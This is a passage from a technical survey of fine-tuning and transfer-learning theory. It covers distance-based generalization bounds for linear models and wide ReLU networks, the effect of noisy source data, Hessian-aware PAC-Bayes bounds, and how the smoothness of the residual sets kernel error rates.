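$$g = c\,\lambda_1 \max\Big\{\sqrt{\tfrac{r}{n_T}},\ \tfrac{r}{n_T},\ \sqrt{\tfrac{q}{n_T}},\ \tfrac{q}{n_T}\Big\}, \qquad r = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lambda_1},$$

where $c$ is an unspecified constant. The number $r$ is an effective dimension. It equals $d$ when all eigenvalues are equal and is close to 1 when one of them dominates. The quantity $g$ limits how badly the target sample can misjudge the covariance: if $g = 0.1$, the sample variance along every direction is within 0.1 of the true variance.

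The proof starts from the fact that the sample has no variance at all in the directions orthogonal to it, so $P_\perp \hat\Sigma P_\perp = 0$. Subtracting this zero from the exact risk gives

$$R = \Delta^\top P_\perp(\Sigma - \hat\Sigma)P_\perp \Delta \;\le\; g\,\|P_\perp\Delta\|^2 .$$

The last step is to bound how much of $\Delta$ remains after the projection. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far the eigenvectors of a matrix can turn when the matrix changes. A direction orthogonal to the sample has variance 0 under $\hat\Sigma$, while a top-$k$ eigenvector has variance of at least $\lambda_k$ under $\Sigma$. The two can overlap substantially only if $\hat\Sigma$ and $\Sigma$ differ by an amount comparable to $\lambda_k$. So $P_\perp$ keeps at most a fraction $g/\lambda_k$ of the length of $P_{\le k}\Delta$, but it may keep all of $P_{>k}\Delta$. Adding the two lengths and squaring gives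 the theorem.

The same distance can therefore add a little or a lot to the bound, depending on its direction. Suppose $\lambda_k = 1$ and $g = 0.1$. One unit of squared distance in the top directions adds 0.002 to the bound, and one unit in the remaining directions adds 0.2. The inputs vary a lot along the top directions, so a modest number of target examples is enough to correct a bad start there. Once $n_T$ exceeds $r$, the contribution from errors in the top directions falls as $n_T^{-3/2}$, while the contribution from the other errors falls only as $n_T^{-1/2}$.

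With very little target data the order reverses, and errors in the top directions increase the risk more. Shachaf and colleagues infer this from the bound, since $g^3$ exceeds $g$ when $g$ is above 1. The conclusion is right, but the bound is weak support for it. If $g$ exceeds $\lambda_k$, the Davis–Kahan step allows $P_\perp$ to keep more than 100% of a vector, which no projection can do. The threshold should also be $\lambda_k$ and not 1, because changing the units of the inputs rescales $g$ and $\lambda_k$ together. The formula for excess risk supports the conclusion better, because it shows that errors in high-variance directions add the most to the risk until the data correct them.

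A simulation in the paper shows both regimes. It uses $d = 1000$ inputs, with 50 eigenvalues equal to 1.5 and the other 950 equal to 0.3. Shachaf and colleagues compared two starts at the same distance from $\theta_T$. One differed from $\theta_T$ only in the 50 high-variance directions, and the other only in the 950 low-variance ones. With no target data, each unit of squared distance adds 1.5 to the risk in the high-variance directions and 0.3 in the others, and with very few examples the start with low-variance errors did better. As $n_T$ grew, the start with high-variance errors became the better one, and its risk fell to about zero well before $n_T$ reached 1,000. Here $r = 360/1.5 = 240$, so if $c$ were 1, $g$ would drop below $\lambda_{50}$ at about 240 examples.

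Shachaf and colleagues also tested the bound on the digit pairs. For each pair of tasks, they measured classification error after fine-tuning and computed three candidate predictors of it. They calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in error that each predictor accounts for. One candidate is a bound that Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved for training from zero, with $\Delta$ substituted for the true coefficients.

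| Predictor of error | $n_T=10$ | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Converted single-task bound | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Bound split at $k = 2$ | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Splitting the distance by direction clearly helps at 10 to 20 examples. At 30 examples, its lead over the converted bound is 0.02, no larger than the reported uncertainty. Plain distance performs fairly well at every sample size. Each $R^2$ is computed from only 20 points from a single dataset, and the table has only one value of $k$, so the result supports the idea of splitting the distance more than it supports this particular formula.

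### A wide two-layer network

The same paper extends the argument to a nonlinear model, a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\max(0,\, w_j\cdot x).$$

The output weights $a_j$ are fixed random signs, so only the hidden weights $w_j$ train. The hidden weights start as Gaussian vectors whose entries have a small standard deviation $\kappa$. All inputs have unit length. The network trains first on the source task and then on the target task, both in the kernel regime. The main theorem does not require the source and target functions to be linear.

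The first step of the proof is to show that the kernel hardly changes during either stage. For this network, the kernel between $x$ and $x'$ is $x\cdot x'$ times the fraction of hidden units that are active on both inputs ($w_j\cdot x$ and $w_j\cdot x'$ are both positive). It can change only if some units switch on or off. Source training moves each $w_j$ by at most an amount proportional to $n_S/\sqrt m$, and fine-tuning moves it by at most $4\sqrt{n_T}\,\|\tilde y\|/(\lambda_0\sqrt m)$. Here $\tilde y = y - f_0(X)$ contains the residual's values at the target inputs, and $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix $H^\infty$ on those inputs. A unit whose weights move by a distance $\rho$ can switch on or off for a given input $x$ only if $|w_j\cdot x|$ was below $\rho$ at the random start, which has probability at most $0.8\,\rho/\kappa$. For example, if no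 weight vector moves by more than 1% of $\kappa$, fewer than 1% of the units are expected to switch on or off for that input. As $m$ grows, $\rho$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, so the kernel stays close to $H^\infty$ from the random start to the end of fine-tuning.

With a fixed kernel, fine-tuning makes the smallest weight change that fits the target labels. The squared length of this change is $\tilde y^\top (H^\infty)^{-1}\tilde y$, which is also the squared RKHS norm of the correction the network learns. At finite width, the result holds up to an error that vanishes as $m$ grows.

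The last step turns movement into a bound on error through Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. For random signs $\varepsilon_i = \pm 1$, the complexity of a class $F$ on the target inputs is

$$\mathcal{R}(F) = \frac{1}{n_T}\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon \sup_{f\in F}\sum_{i=1}^{n_T} \varepsilon_i f(x_i).$$

The complexity is zero for a class with a single function, because the signs average out, and 1 for a class that can produce every pattern of $\pm 1$ outputs and no outputs of larger magnitude. Standard theory bounds the expected loss by the training loss, plus twice the complexity, plus a term for the randomness of the training sample.

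Take $F$ to be all networks whose weights lie within a total distance $B$ of the pretrained start, with no single unit moving far. Few units switch, so each network in $F$ computes nearly $f_0$ plus a linear function of the weight change. The pretrained function $f_0$ was fixed before the target sample arrived and adds nothing to the complexity, however complicated it is. The linear part contributes at most $B/\sqrt{n_T}$, because each gradient has length at most 1 and a randomly signed sum of $n_T$ such gradients has length of about $\sqrt{n_T}$ at most. The value of $B$ depends on the data, so the proof applies the bound to $B = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ at once and pays a logarithmic term for it. The result, for a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the prediction does, is

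$$R \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\frac{\tilde y^\top (H^\infty)^{-1}\tilde y}{n_T}} \;+\; O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(n_T/(\lambda_0 p)\big)}{n_T}}\right),$$

with probability at least $1-p$.

If both tasks are linear and source training was perfect, the residual values are $\tilde y = X\Delta$. For inputs of length 1 with inner product $t$, the infinite-width kernel equals $t/4 + t\arcsin(t)/(2\pi)$. The $\arcsin$ part only adds to the kernel matrix, in the sense that it makes no quadratic form smaller, so $H^\infty$ is at least $XX^\top/4$. Inverting reverses the inequality:

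$$\tilde y^\top (H^\infty)^{-1}\tilde y \;\le\; 4\,\Delta^\top X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}X\Delta \;=\; 4\,\|P_\parallel\Delta\|^2 \;\le\; 4\,\|\Delta\|^2 .$$

The square root is therefore at most $2\|\Delta\|$. Shachaf and colleagues use the slightly larger value $3\|\Delta\|$, which they take from a more general theorem, and obtain

$$R \;\le\; \frac{6\,\|\theta_T - \theta_S\|}{\sqrt{n_T}} + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(n_T/(\lambda_0 p)\big)}{n_T}}\right).$$

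The leading term falls to 0.1 with 3,600 target examples at a distance of 1 and with 900 at a distance of 0.5, so halving the distance cuts the data needed for this term to a quarter. The logarithmic term does not shrink with the distance, so the bound is still of order $\sqrt{\log n_T/n_T}$ when the distance is zero. Because the loss never exceeds 1, the bound is informative only when $n_T$ exceeds $36\|\Delta\|^2$. At a distance of 1, it would therefore be useless for the digit experiments, which use 10 to 30 examples.

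For a random start, the corresponding leading term is $3\sqrt2\,\|\theta_T\|/\sqrt{n_T}$. Shachaf and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is better exactly when $\|\Delta\| < \|\theta_T\|/\sqrt 2$, which is too strong because they only compare two upper bounds. The factor $\sqrt2$ also seems to come from the proof. The proof for fine-tuning allows every hidden unit to be active on every input, but only about half are active at a random start, and source training switches very few units on or off in this regime. Counting the active units more carefully should change the condition to $\|\Delta\| < \|\theta_T\|$.

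Despite its simple form, the theorem assumes that labels have no noise and that source training reproduces $\theta_S\cdot x$ almost exactly. Shachaf and colleagues note that an approximate version would need on the order of $\|\theta_S\|^2/\epsilon^2$ source examples for a source error of $\epsilon$. There is no matching lower bound. The required width grows with the sixth power of $n_S$, which for 12,000 source digits is about $3\times10^{24}$ before any other factor. Wide networks of ordinary size often follow kernel formulas well, so this requirement probably reflects the proof technique more than what networks need. More fundamentally, the theorem cannot account for pretraining improving the features, which is the usual limit of analyzing source training in the kernel regime.

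The final bound also discards information about direction, which the linear theorem showed to be important. The expression one step earlier, $\tilde y^\top (H^\infty)^{-1}\tilde y$, retains some of this information because it gives more weight to residuals along low-eigenvalue directions of the kernel. Shachaf and colleagues conjecture that a split like the one in the linear theorem also holds for the network, with the covariance of the NTK features replacing the covariance of the inputs.

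### Noisy and incomplete source training

So far $\theta_S$ has stood for the true source coefficients. Real source training sees noisy labels and sometimes has fewer examples than weights. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, analyse a model that fits noisy source labels exactly, starting from zero, and then fits noisy target labels exactly, starting from the result. Let $\tau_S^2$ and $\tau_T^2$ be the two noise variances. For Gaussian inputs with all eigenvalues equal to 1, and with both sample sizes below $d - 1$, their formulas for the average excess risk combine into

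$$\Big(1-\frac{n_T}{d}\Big)\,D \;+\; \tau_T^2\,\frac{n_T}{d-n_T-1},$$

$$D = \Big(1-\frac{n_S}{d}\Big)\|\theta_T\|^2 + \frac{n_S}{d}\,\|\Delta\|^2 + \tau_S^2\,\frac{n_S}{d-n_S-1}.$$

This is an equation, not a bound. $D$ is the expected squared distance from the weights that source training produced to $\theta_T$. It has three parts: one for the directions that the source sample missed, where the weights are still zero; one for model shift in the directions it covered; and one for source noise. When all directions have equal variance, distance is exactly the right measure of a starting point, provided it is measured from the trained weights rather than from the true source coefficients.

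Training from zero gives the same formula with $\|\theta_T\|^2$ in place of $D$. Pretraining therefore helps on average exactly when $D < \|\theta_T\|^2$, which simplifies to

$$\|\Delta\|^2 + \frac{d\,\tau_S^2}{d-n_S-1} \;<\; \|\theta_T\|^2 .$$

The amount of target data and the noise in it affect the size of the gain or loss but not its sign, because neither appears in this condition.

Dar, LeJeune and Baraniuk (2021), in *The Common Intuition to Transfer Learning Can Win or Lose*, derive the same condition differently. They centre a ridge penalty of strength $\mu$ on the noisy source solution and compare the result with ordinary ridge regression on the target data, using the best $\mu$ for each method. In their model the coefficients are random, with no preferred direction, so squared lengths become averages. The best penalty is $\mu = d\,\tau_T^2/D$ for transfer and $d\,\tau_T^2/\|\theta_T\|^2$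 for ridge. With these values, the two error formulas differ only in that transfer has $D$ where ridge has $\|\theta_T\|^2$, so transfer wins whenever $D$ is smaller than $\|\theta_T\|^2$. The comparison is demanding because, under their Gaussian assumption, well-tuned ridge is the best possible method that uses target data alone. Any gain over it must therefore come from information in the source task, not from better regularisation.

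Their analysis also covers $n_S > d+1$, where the source sample determines every coefficient and $D$ becomes $\|\Delta\|^2 + d\,\tau_S^2/(n_S-d-1)$. The table shows how $D$ changes with the amount of source data for $d = 1000$, $\|\theta_T\|^2 = 10$, $\|\Delta\|^2 = 4$ and $\tau_S^2 = 1$.

| $n_S$ | Missed directions | Model shift | Source noise | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
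| 300 | 7 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 8.6 |
| 591 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| 900 | 1 | 3.6 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Pretraining on between 833 and 1,167 source examples does harm, even though for the same two tasks 591 examples help and 2,000 help more. When $n_S$ is close to $d$, the source data barely determine the weights, and fitting noisy labels exactly requires very large coefficients, so the error peaks. Kim and colleagues derive the best source size below $d$, which is 591 here, and observe that further source examples always reduce the benefit. This holds only for source sizes below the peak. Dar and colleagues found the peak in simulations with 64 target and 128 source examples. For closely related tasks, transfer beat ridge regression at almost every number of weights except those near 128. A penalty on the source model should remove most of the peak, since a ridge penalty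 does so for a single task.

When the eigenvalues are unequal, Kim and colleagues prove upper bounds instead of an equation. Up to constants, and apart from the effects of label noise, the error is at most $g\,\|\Delta\|^2 + g_S\,\|\theta_T\|^2$, where $g$ is essentially the covariance-estimation term from the linear theorem and $g_S$ is its counterpart for the source sample. More source data shrink the second term, while the first depends on the distance and the target data. Their results concern benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well. This happens when a few high-variance directions carry the signal and a very large number of low-variance directions absorb the noise. They also prove that the error is at least a constant times the part caused by noise in the target labels.

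In one of their simulations, with 25 target examples and 75 from each of three sources, fine-tuning from any one source beat training on the target alone, even when the squared distance between source and target was 60% of $\|\theta_T\|^2$. A rival method that fits the data from all tasks exactly and at once did far worse. Labels from tasks with different coefficients are inconsistent with one another, and a model that has to fit them all exactly fits the inconsistencies as if they were signal.

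In practice, $\|\Delta\|$ is unknown. Kim and colleagues therefore use five-fold cross-validation on the target data to estimate the error of fine-tuning from each source. They keep only sources that do about as well as target-only training or better, then average the corresponding fine-tuned models, giving more weight to those with lower error. In their simulations, this procedure filtered out a harmful source, but they have not proved that it identifies the right sources.

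Penalizing distance from the source weights may not be the best way to use even a good source. Dar and colleagues also consider source coefficients that are a known linear transformation of the target coefficients plus noise. When the transformation blurs neighbouring coefficients, the distance penalty helps only over a limited range of model sizes and performs worse as the number of weights grows further. The best linear estimator, which treats the source solution as an extra set of noisy measurements, does much better in this case, but it requires knowing the transformation and the noise levels, which a developer rarely would.

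### Distance bounds for networks that learn features

In a network that learns features, no fixed kernel relates how far the weights move to a property of the source and target tasks. The available bounds for such networks instead use the distance the weights moved during training.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, argued for measuring distance from the start, using randomly initialized networks. They trained networks with four hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and varied the width. As the networks got wider, the distance stayed roughly constant or even fell, apart from a slight rise at very large widths. This is consistent with test error, which does not get worse with width. The distance also grew as they replaced more of the labels with random ones, as a measure of generalization should. Distance from the origin is a much worse measure. An untrained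 random network has nearly equal error on training and new data, because it has not used the training data, yet the product of its squared layer norms grows as a power of the width. Its distance from its own start is zero. The argument carries over to fine-tuning, where the pretrained weights may be very far from the origin without increasing a bound based on distance from the start.

A proof is harder to obtain. Nagarajan and Kolter proved a width-independent complexity bound only for networks with linear activations, and it grows as $(\rho+1)^L/\sqrt n$ for distance $\rho$, $L$ layers and $n$ examples. With $\rho = 3$ and $L = 5$, the numerator is 1,024, while $\sqrt n$ is about 245 for the full MNIST training set. For nonlinear networks, measuring distance from the starting point improves a known PAC-Bayes bound by a factor of the square root of the width, but the bound still depends on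 width. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) still lists the question of whether distance from the starting point is enough to explain generalisation as open.

There are good reasons to doubt that the distance between the initial and final weights determines how well a fine-tuned model generalises. Shachaf and colleagues point to systematic tests in which distance-based bounds predicted generalisation poorly, and to theoretical work showing that gradient descent in deep networks does not in general minimise a norm. In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, fine-tuning from $(2,1)$ and from $(2,-1)$ moves the weights by the same distance, 0.4, but the final risk is 25 times as high from $(2,-1)$. Training from zero moves the weights six times as far and still reaches a lower risk than training from $(2,-1)$. This is possible because the final risk comes from the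 errors that training left uncorrected, while the distance measures only those it corrected. A distance bound can hold only because, with enough random examples, a model that needed a small correction on the sample is unlikely to need a large one elsewhere.

Distance also depends on the arbitrary scale of each layer's weights. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the function unchanged. If both source and target are rescaled this way, the distance grows tenfold in the first layer and shrinks tenfold in the next. The total distance over all layers can therefore differ greatly for the same pair of functions.

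In response, work on fine-tuning has treated layers separately and measured how sensitive the loss is to each. *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks* sets a separate limit on how far each layer may move from its pretrained weights, in keeping with the common view that different layers of an image model do different jobs. Its PAC-Bayes analysis motivates measuring the distance moved in each layer and the loss after the fine-tuned weights are randomly perturbed. It also shows that layer-wise limits keep a network from memorising wrong labels.

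*Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees* (2022) puts sensitivity into the bound itself. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and its trace measures how sharply the loss curves. A rough calculation shows why it should appear. Suppose that a layer moved a distance $\alpha$ and its Hessian has trace $h$. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to weights with added Gaussian noise, say of variance $\sigma^2$. The noise raises the loss by about $\sigma^2 h/2$. With a prior centred on the pretrained weights, the divergence term is about $\alpha^2/(2\sigma^2 n_T)$. More noise increases the first cost and reduces the second, and the best compromise gives a total of

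$$\alpha\,\sqrt{\frac{h}{n_T}} .$$

A layer that moved by 2 with a trace of 4 then contributes $4/\sqrt{n_T}$, and a layer that moved by only 0.5 with a trace of 400 contributes $10/\sqrt{n_T}$. As in linear regression, a long distance can contribute less than a short one if the loss is insensitive to movement in that layer. Rescaling the layers also leaves the product $\alpha\sqrt h$ unchanged, because multiplying a layer by 10 and compensating in the next makes $\alpha$ ten times larger and $h$ a hundred times smaller.

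The guarantee covers ordinary fine-tuning, with or without early stopping, and fine-tuning with an explicit distance limit. In the paper's experiments, explicit limits kept the weights closer to the pretrained start than early stopping did, which makes the distance part of the bound smaller, though the bound also depends on the curvature.

Both the distance and the Hessian are known only after fine-tuning, so a developer can use such a bound to check a finished model or to design a penalty, but not to choose between two pretrained models without fine-tuning both. Predicting the error from the tasks alone requires a model simple enough to solve. *Features are fate* (2024) studies a linear network that learns features on the source task and then trains only its last layer on the target. It finds that the main part of the error depends on the angle between the source and target coefficients,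 not on the distance between them.

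## How the smoothness of the residual affects the error rate

The distance bound for wide networks falls as $n_T^{-1/2}$, whatever function the network has to learn. The error of kernel regression can fall faster than this if the function is smooth, and much more slowly if it is rough. In fine-tuning, the function to learn is the residual, so the pretrained start can change the rate as well as the constant in front of it.

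### Why error falls as a power of the sample size

Smoothness here is relative to a kernel. Suppose that the kernel's eigenvalues fall as a power, $\lambda_j = j^{-\beta}$, and that a function has component $c_j$ along the $j$-th eigenfunction. Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel*, define the function's relative smoothness as the largest $s$ (strictly, the supremum) for which the sum

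$$R^2 = \sum_j \frac{c_j^2}{\lambda_j^{s}}$$

is finite. With $s = 1$, $R$ is the RKHS norm. Eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues usually oscillate quickly, so a function with a large $s$ has little fine detail. Statisticians call an assumption about $s$ a source condition.

A simplified model in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) shows how $s$ and $\beta$ determine the rate. The data provide one noisy measurement of each component, with variance $1/n_T$, and gradient flow starts from zero. After time $t$ the expected squared error is

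$$\sum_j e^{-2\lambda_j t}\, c_j^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_j \big(1 - e^{-\lambda_j t}\big)^2 .$$

By time $t$, training has fitted the directions with $\lambda_j > 1/t$. There are about $t^{1/\beta}$ of these, and each adds noise of $1/n_T$. In the remaining directions $\lambda_j$ is below $1/t$, so their squared components sum to at most $R^2 t^{-s}$. The total is therefore about $R^2 t^{-s} + t^{1/\beta}/n_T$. The best stopping time makes the two terms about equal, at $t = (R^2 n_T)^{\beta/(s\beta+1)}$, where the error is of order

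$$R^{\,2/(s\beta+1)}\; n_T^{-s\beta/(s\beta+1)} .$$

For $\beta = 2$, the error falls as $n_T^{-2/3}$ when $s = 1$ and as $n_T^{-4/5}$ when $s = 2$.

Chen and colleagues give the same rate as an upper bound for kernel gradient flow on random samples. The bound holds for every function of a given smoothness, under a technical condition on the kernel. Li, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Error Curves for Analytic Spectral Algorithms under Power-law Decay*, derive the exact order of the error, not just an upper bound, for kernel gradient descent at each noise level and stopping time. Power laws are an idealisation, but *Error Scaling Laws for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions* (2022) cites measurements in which power laws describe MNIST and Fashion-MNIST reasonably well under several standard kernels.

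The error rate of ridge regression stops improving once the smoothness $s$ exceeds 2, which is called the saturation effect. A ridge penalty of strength $1/t$ leaves a fraction $1/(1+\lambda_j t)$ of the error in each direction, so even in the top direction the squared error falls no faster than $t^{-2}$. Gradient flow leaves a fraction $e^{-\lambda_j t}$ and does not saturate. *Optimal Confidence Band for Kernel Gradient Flow Estimator* (2026) compared the two methods on a target that is a single eigenfunction, for which $s$ is infinite. Gradient flow had the lower worst-point error and showed no saturation. If the residual is very smooth, early stopping can therefore achieve a faster rate than a ridge penalty centred on the pretrained weights.

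### Smaller residuals and smoother residuals

Suppose the pretrained function equals 0.9 times the target function. The residual is then a tenth of the target, so its $R^2$ is a hundredth as large, but its components decay at the same rate, so $s$ does not change. With $\beta = 2$ and $s = 1$, the error falls by a factor of $100^{1/3} \approx 4.6$ at every sample size, as much as it would with ten times the target data.

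Suppose instead that the starting point reproduces the target's fine detail and leaves a residual of the same norm but with $s = 2$. The table compares these starting points, with all other constants set to 1.

| $n_T$ | Zero start | Residual ten times smaller | Smoother residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 100,000 | 0.00046 | 0.00010 | 0.00010 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0000046 | 0.0000010 | 0.0000004 |

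The smoother residual gives lower error only after 100,000 examples. Fine-tuning often uses far fewer, so a smaller constant can reduce error more than a faster rate.

A pretrained starting function can also make the error rate worse. If the starting function and the target differ in smoothness, the residual is only as smooth as the rougher of the two, because the smoother function has no matching fine detail to cancel the rougher one's. Pretraining improves the rate only if the starting function has the same fine detail as the target, so that subtraction removes it.

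### Rough random starts

Standard random initialization slows the rate. Many kernel analyses assume that the network outputs zero before training, but Chen and colleagues instead study fully connected ReLU networks with standard random weights. As the width grows, the initial output approaches a random function drawn from a Gaussian process. By the residual formula for kernel regression, starting from this function is equivalent to starting from zero and learning the target minus the function.

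The smoothness of the random function follows from two spectra. For inputs of dimension $d$, the eigenvalues of the NTK fall as $j^{-(d+1)/d}$. The random function has its own covariance kernel, whose eigenvalues fall as $j^{-(d+3)/d}$. On a sphere with uniformly distributed inputs, the two kernels share eigenfunctions, so the random function's squared component $c_j^2$ averages about $j^{-(d+3)/d}$. The sum that defines smoothness then has terms of order

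$$j^{\,s(d+1)/d \,-\, (d+3)/d},$$

and it converges only if $s < 3/(d+1)$. Chen and colleagues prove that this threshold also holds on general bounded domains. Putting $s = 3/(d+1)$ and $\beta = (d+1)/d$ into the general rate gives $n^{-3/(d+3)}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples.

The next table compares this rate with the rate from a zero start for a target of smoothness 1. The last two columns give the factor by which the dataset must grow to cut the error tenfold.

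| $d$ | Rate, random start | Rate, zero start | Data factor, random start | Data factor, zero start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $n^{-0.38}$ | $n^{-0.55}$ | 464 | 68 |
| 10 | $n^{-0.23}$ | $n^{-0.52}$ | about 21,500 | 81 |

A smoother target does not improve the error rate from a random start, because the initial function makes the residual rough. Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error arbitrarily close to $n^{-3/(d+3)}$. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, they also prove a lower bound at this rate, which holds for any stopping time that grows with $n$. They also trained networks of width $20n$ on a smooth target with $d = 5$ and $d = 10$. In both cases, the error fell more slowly from a standard start than from a "mirrored" one, which subtracts the outputs of two identical copies of the network so that the initial output is zero.

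With the 784 pixels of MNIST, the predicted rate would be $n^{-0.004}$, so halving the error would take about $2^{262}$ times as much data. Real networks do far better. Chen and colleagues estimate that the label functions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST have smoothness well above $3/(d+1)$, and they conclude that NTK theory cannot fully explain how well networks predict. Networks may also do better than the predicted rate because real images are far from uniform on a sphere. The size of the initial output also affects the error. With $d = 10$, the factor $R^{2/(s\beta+1)}$ is about $R^{1.5}$, so making the random output ten times smaller should reduce the error it causes by a factor of about 35, without changing the rate.

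The result is also relevant to a network that pretrains in the kernel regime. Source training corrects the random initial function mainly in directions with large eigenvalues, so some of its roughness should remain when fine-tuning begins. More source data would shrink this remainder but not make it smooth.

### Learning the offset between two functions

Lin and Reimherr (2024), in *Smoothness Adaptive Hypothesis Transfer Learning*, analyse a method designed for a smooth residual. They write the target function as $f_T = f_S + f_\delta$, where $f_S$ is the source function and $f_\delta$ is the residual. Both tasks draw inputs from the same distribution. They measure smoothness with Sobolev spaces, where a function belongs to $H^m$ if its derivatives up to order $m$ have finite mean square. The source and target functions belong to $H^{m_0}$, and the residual belongs to $H^m$ with $m \ge m_0$.

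Lin and Reimherr use the translation technique described earlier, which fits one kernel model to the source data and a second to the first model's errors on the target data. Both models use kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel, which is smooth enough to avoid saturation. Lin and Reimherr also choose the penalty separately for each model, which the earlier technique did not do. For each candidate smoothness $\alpha$, the theory gives a penalty that shrinks exponentially in $n^{2/(2\alpha+d)}$. They fit one model per candidate on part of the data and keep the one with the lowest error on the rest, so the user does not need to know $m_0$ or $m$.

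Up to logarithmic factors, Lin and Reimherr prove that the error is at most a constant times

$$n_S^{-2m_0/(2m_0+d)} \;+\; \xi\; n_T^{-2m/(2m+d)}, \qquad \xi = \frac{h^2}{\|f_S\|^2},$$

where $h$ is an upper limit on the norm of the offset in $H^m$ and $\|f_S\|$ is the norm of the source function in $H^{m_0}$. The first term is the error in learning the source function and the second is the error in learning the offset. Each exponent is the general rate with $s\beta$ equal to twice the number of derivatives divided by $d$. They also prove a lower bound of the same form for every possible method. It can only apply when source data are more plentiful than target data, since otherwise training on the target alone could beat it.

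Training on the target alone has a minimax rate of $n_T^{-2m_0/(2m_0+d)}$. With $d = 1$, $m_0 = 1$, $m = 3$, $\xi = 1$, 10,000 source examples and 100 target examples, this gives an error of 0.046, ignoring constants and logarithms. Transfer gives less than half that, 0.021, with 0.002 from the source term and 0.019 from the offset term. More source data would hardly reduce the transfer error, because most of it comes from the offset term.

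Simulations show the same pattern. When Lin and Reimherr fixed $n_T$ at 50 and increased $n_S$, the error fell and then levelled off. Smoother offsets gave lower errors. When $n_S$ grew as $n_T^{3/2}$, the method beat target-only kernel regression in every setting.

The factor $\xi$ is less convincing than the exponents. It implies that making the offset ten times smaller makes the error a hundred times smaller. But the noise in the target labels does not shrink with the offset, and the balance derived at the start of this section gives a factor of $h^{2d/(2m+d)}$ instead of $h^2$. With $d = 1$ and $m = 3$, a tenfold reduction in the offset only about halves the error.

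Unlike this method, fine-tuning a wide network uses the same kernel in both stages. Lin and Reimherr point out that, with ridge regression and a kernel matched to $f_S$, saturation prevents any further gain once $m$ exceeds $2m_0$. Gradient descent should avoid this limit if the stopping time for fine-tuning is chosen to suit the offset rather than the source function. Lin and Reimherr's assumptions also exclude a source function rougher than the target, a case they leave open. The random-start result suggests that such a source function could be harmful, because subtracting it from a smooth target leaves a rough offset.

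### Using the source prediction as an input

Subtracting $f_S$ does not help in some easy cases. If $f_T = 0.5 f_S$, the residual is $-0.5 f_S = -f_T$, which is as large and as rough as the target. Kernel regression on the residual then has no advantage over training from zero, even though the scale factor is the only unknown.

Chai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SMART Fine-tuning Factor Augmented Neural Lasso*, avoid this problem by giving the source prediction to a new network as an extra input. They assume that

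$$f_T(x) = h\big(z(x),\, f_S(x)\big),$$

where $z(x)$ contains a few other features and $h$ is a simple function. The source model stays frozen, and target training estimates only $h$. An additive offset is a special case, as are rescaling and rules that apply only where the source prediction is positive.

They measure complexity by $\gamma$, the number of derivatives divided by the number of inputs, for the hardest part of a function built from simpler ones. Up to logarithms, the main terms of their error bound are

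$$(n_S+n_T)^{-2\gamma_S/(2\gamma_S+1)} \;+\; n_T^{-2\gamma/(2\gamma+1)},$$

with $\gamma_S$ for the source function and $\gamma$ for $h$. Smaller terms account for selecting relevant inputs and estimating hidden factors that drive many inputs at once. A lower bound matches the whole expression up to logarithms. Training on the target alone replaces $n_S+n_T$ with $n_T$ in the first term. Transfer therefore improves the rate when source data are much more plentiful and $h$ is simpler than the source function.

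For example, suppose the source function has two derivatives and five inputs, so $\gamma_S = 0.4$, and $h$ has two derivatives and two inputs, so $\gamma = 1$. With 1,000 target examples and no source data, the terms are 0.046 and 0.010. Adding 100,000 source examples reduces the first term to 0.006.

If the source is useless, the new network can ignore the extra input, and the method still achieves the best rate possible from target data alone. Chai and colleagues describe this as robustness to negative transfer, but the guarantee covers only the rate, so the error can still be higher by a constant factor.

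The simulations used 10,000 input variables, 5,000 source training examples and 10 to 1,000 target training examples. The method had the lowest error of all the practical methods, and its error approached that of a network given the true source function and hidden factors. The target was half the source function plus three linear terms, which is close to the case where subtraction fails. The theory does not describe ordinary fine-tuning, because the pretrained weights stay fixed. Its bound is also for the exact minimum of a penalised training loss, which gradient descent may not find.

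### Early stopping from a pretrained start

Sun and Raskutti's early-stopping theory does let the pretrained weights move. Its central lemma is the linearisation described earlier, which has a proof in three steps:

1. Pretraining from random weights moves the weights by a distance of at most order $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the width.
2. Fine-tuning moves them by a similar distance, so they remain in a slightly larger neighbourhood of the random weights. Throughout this neighbourhood, the network's gradients change slowly.
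3. The kernel therefore changes by at most order $1/\sqrt m$ during fine-tuning, and the network is nearly linear in the weight change.

The error at any time is then at most the sum of a bias term, a noise term and a term for the drift of the kernel. The stopping rule uses the eigenvalues $\hat\lambda_i$ of the kernel matrix on the target inputs, divided by $n_T$. It finds the smallest $\varrho$ for which

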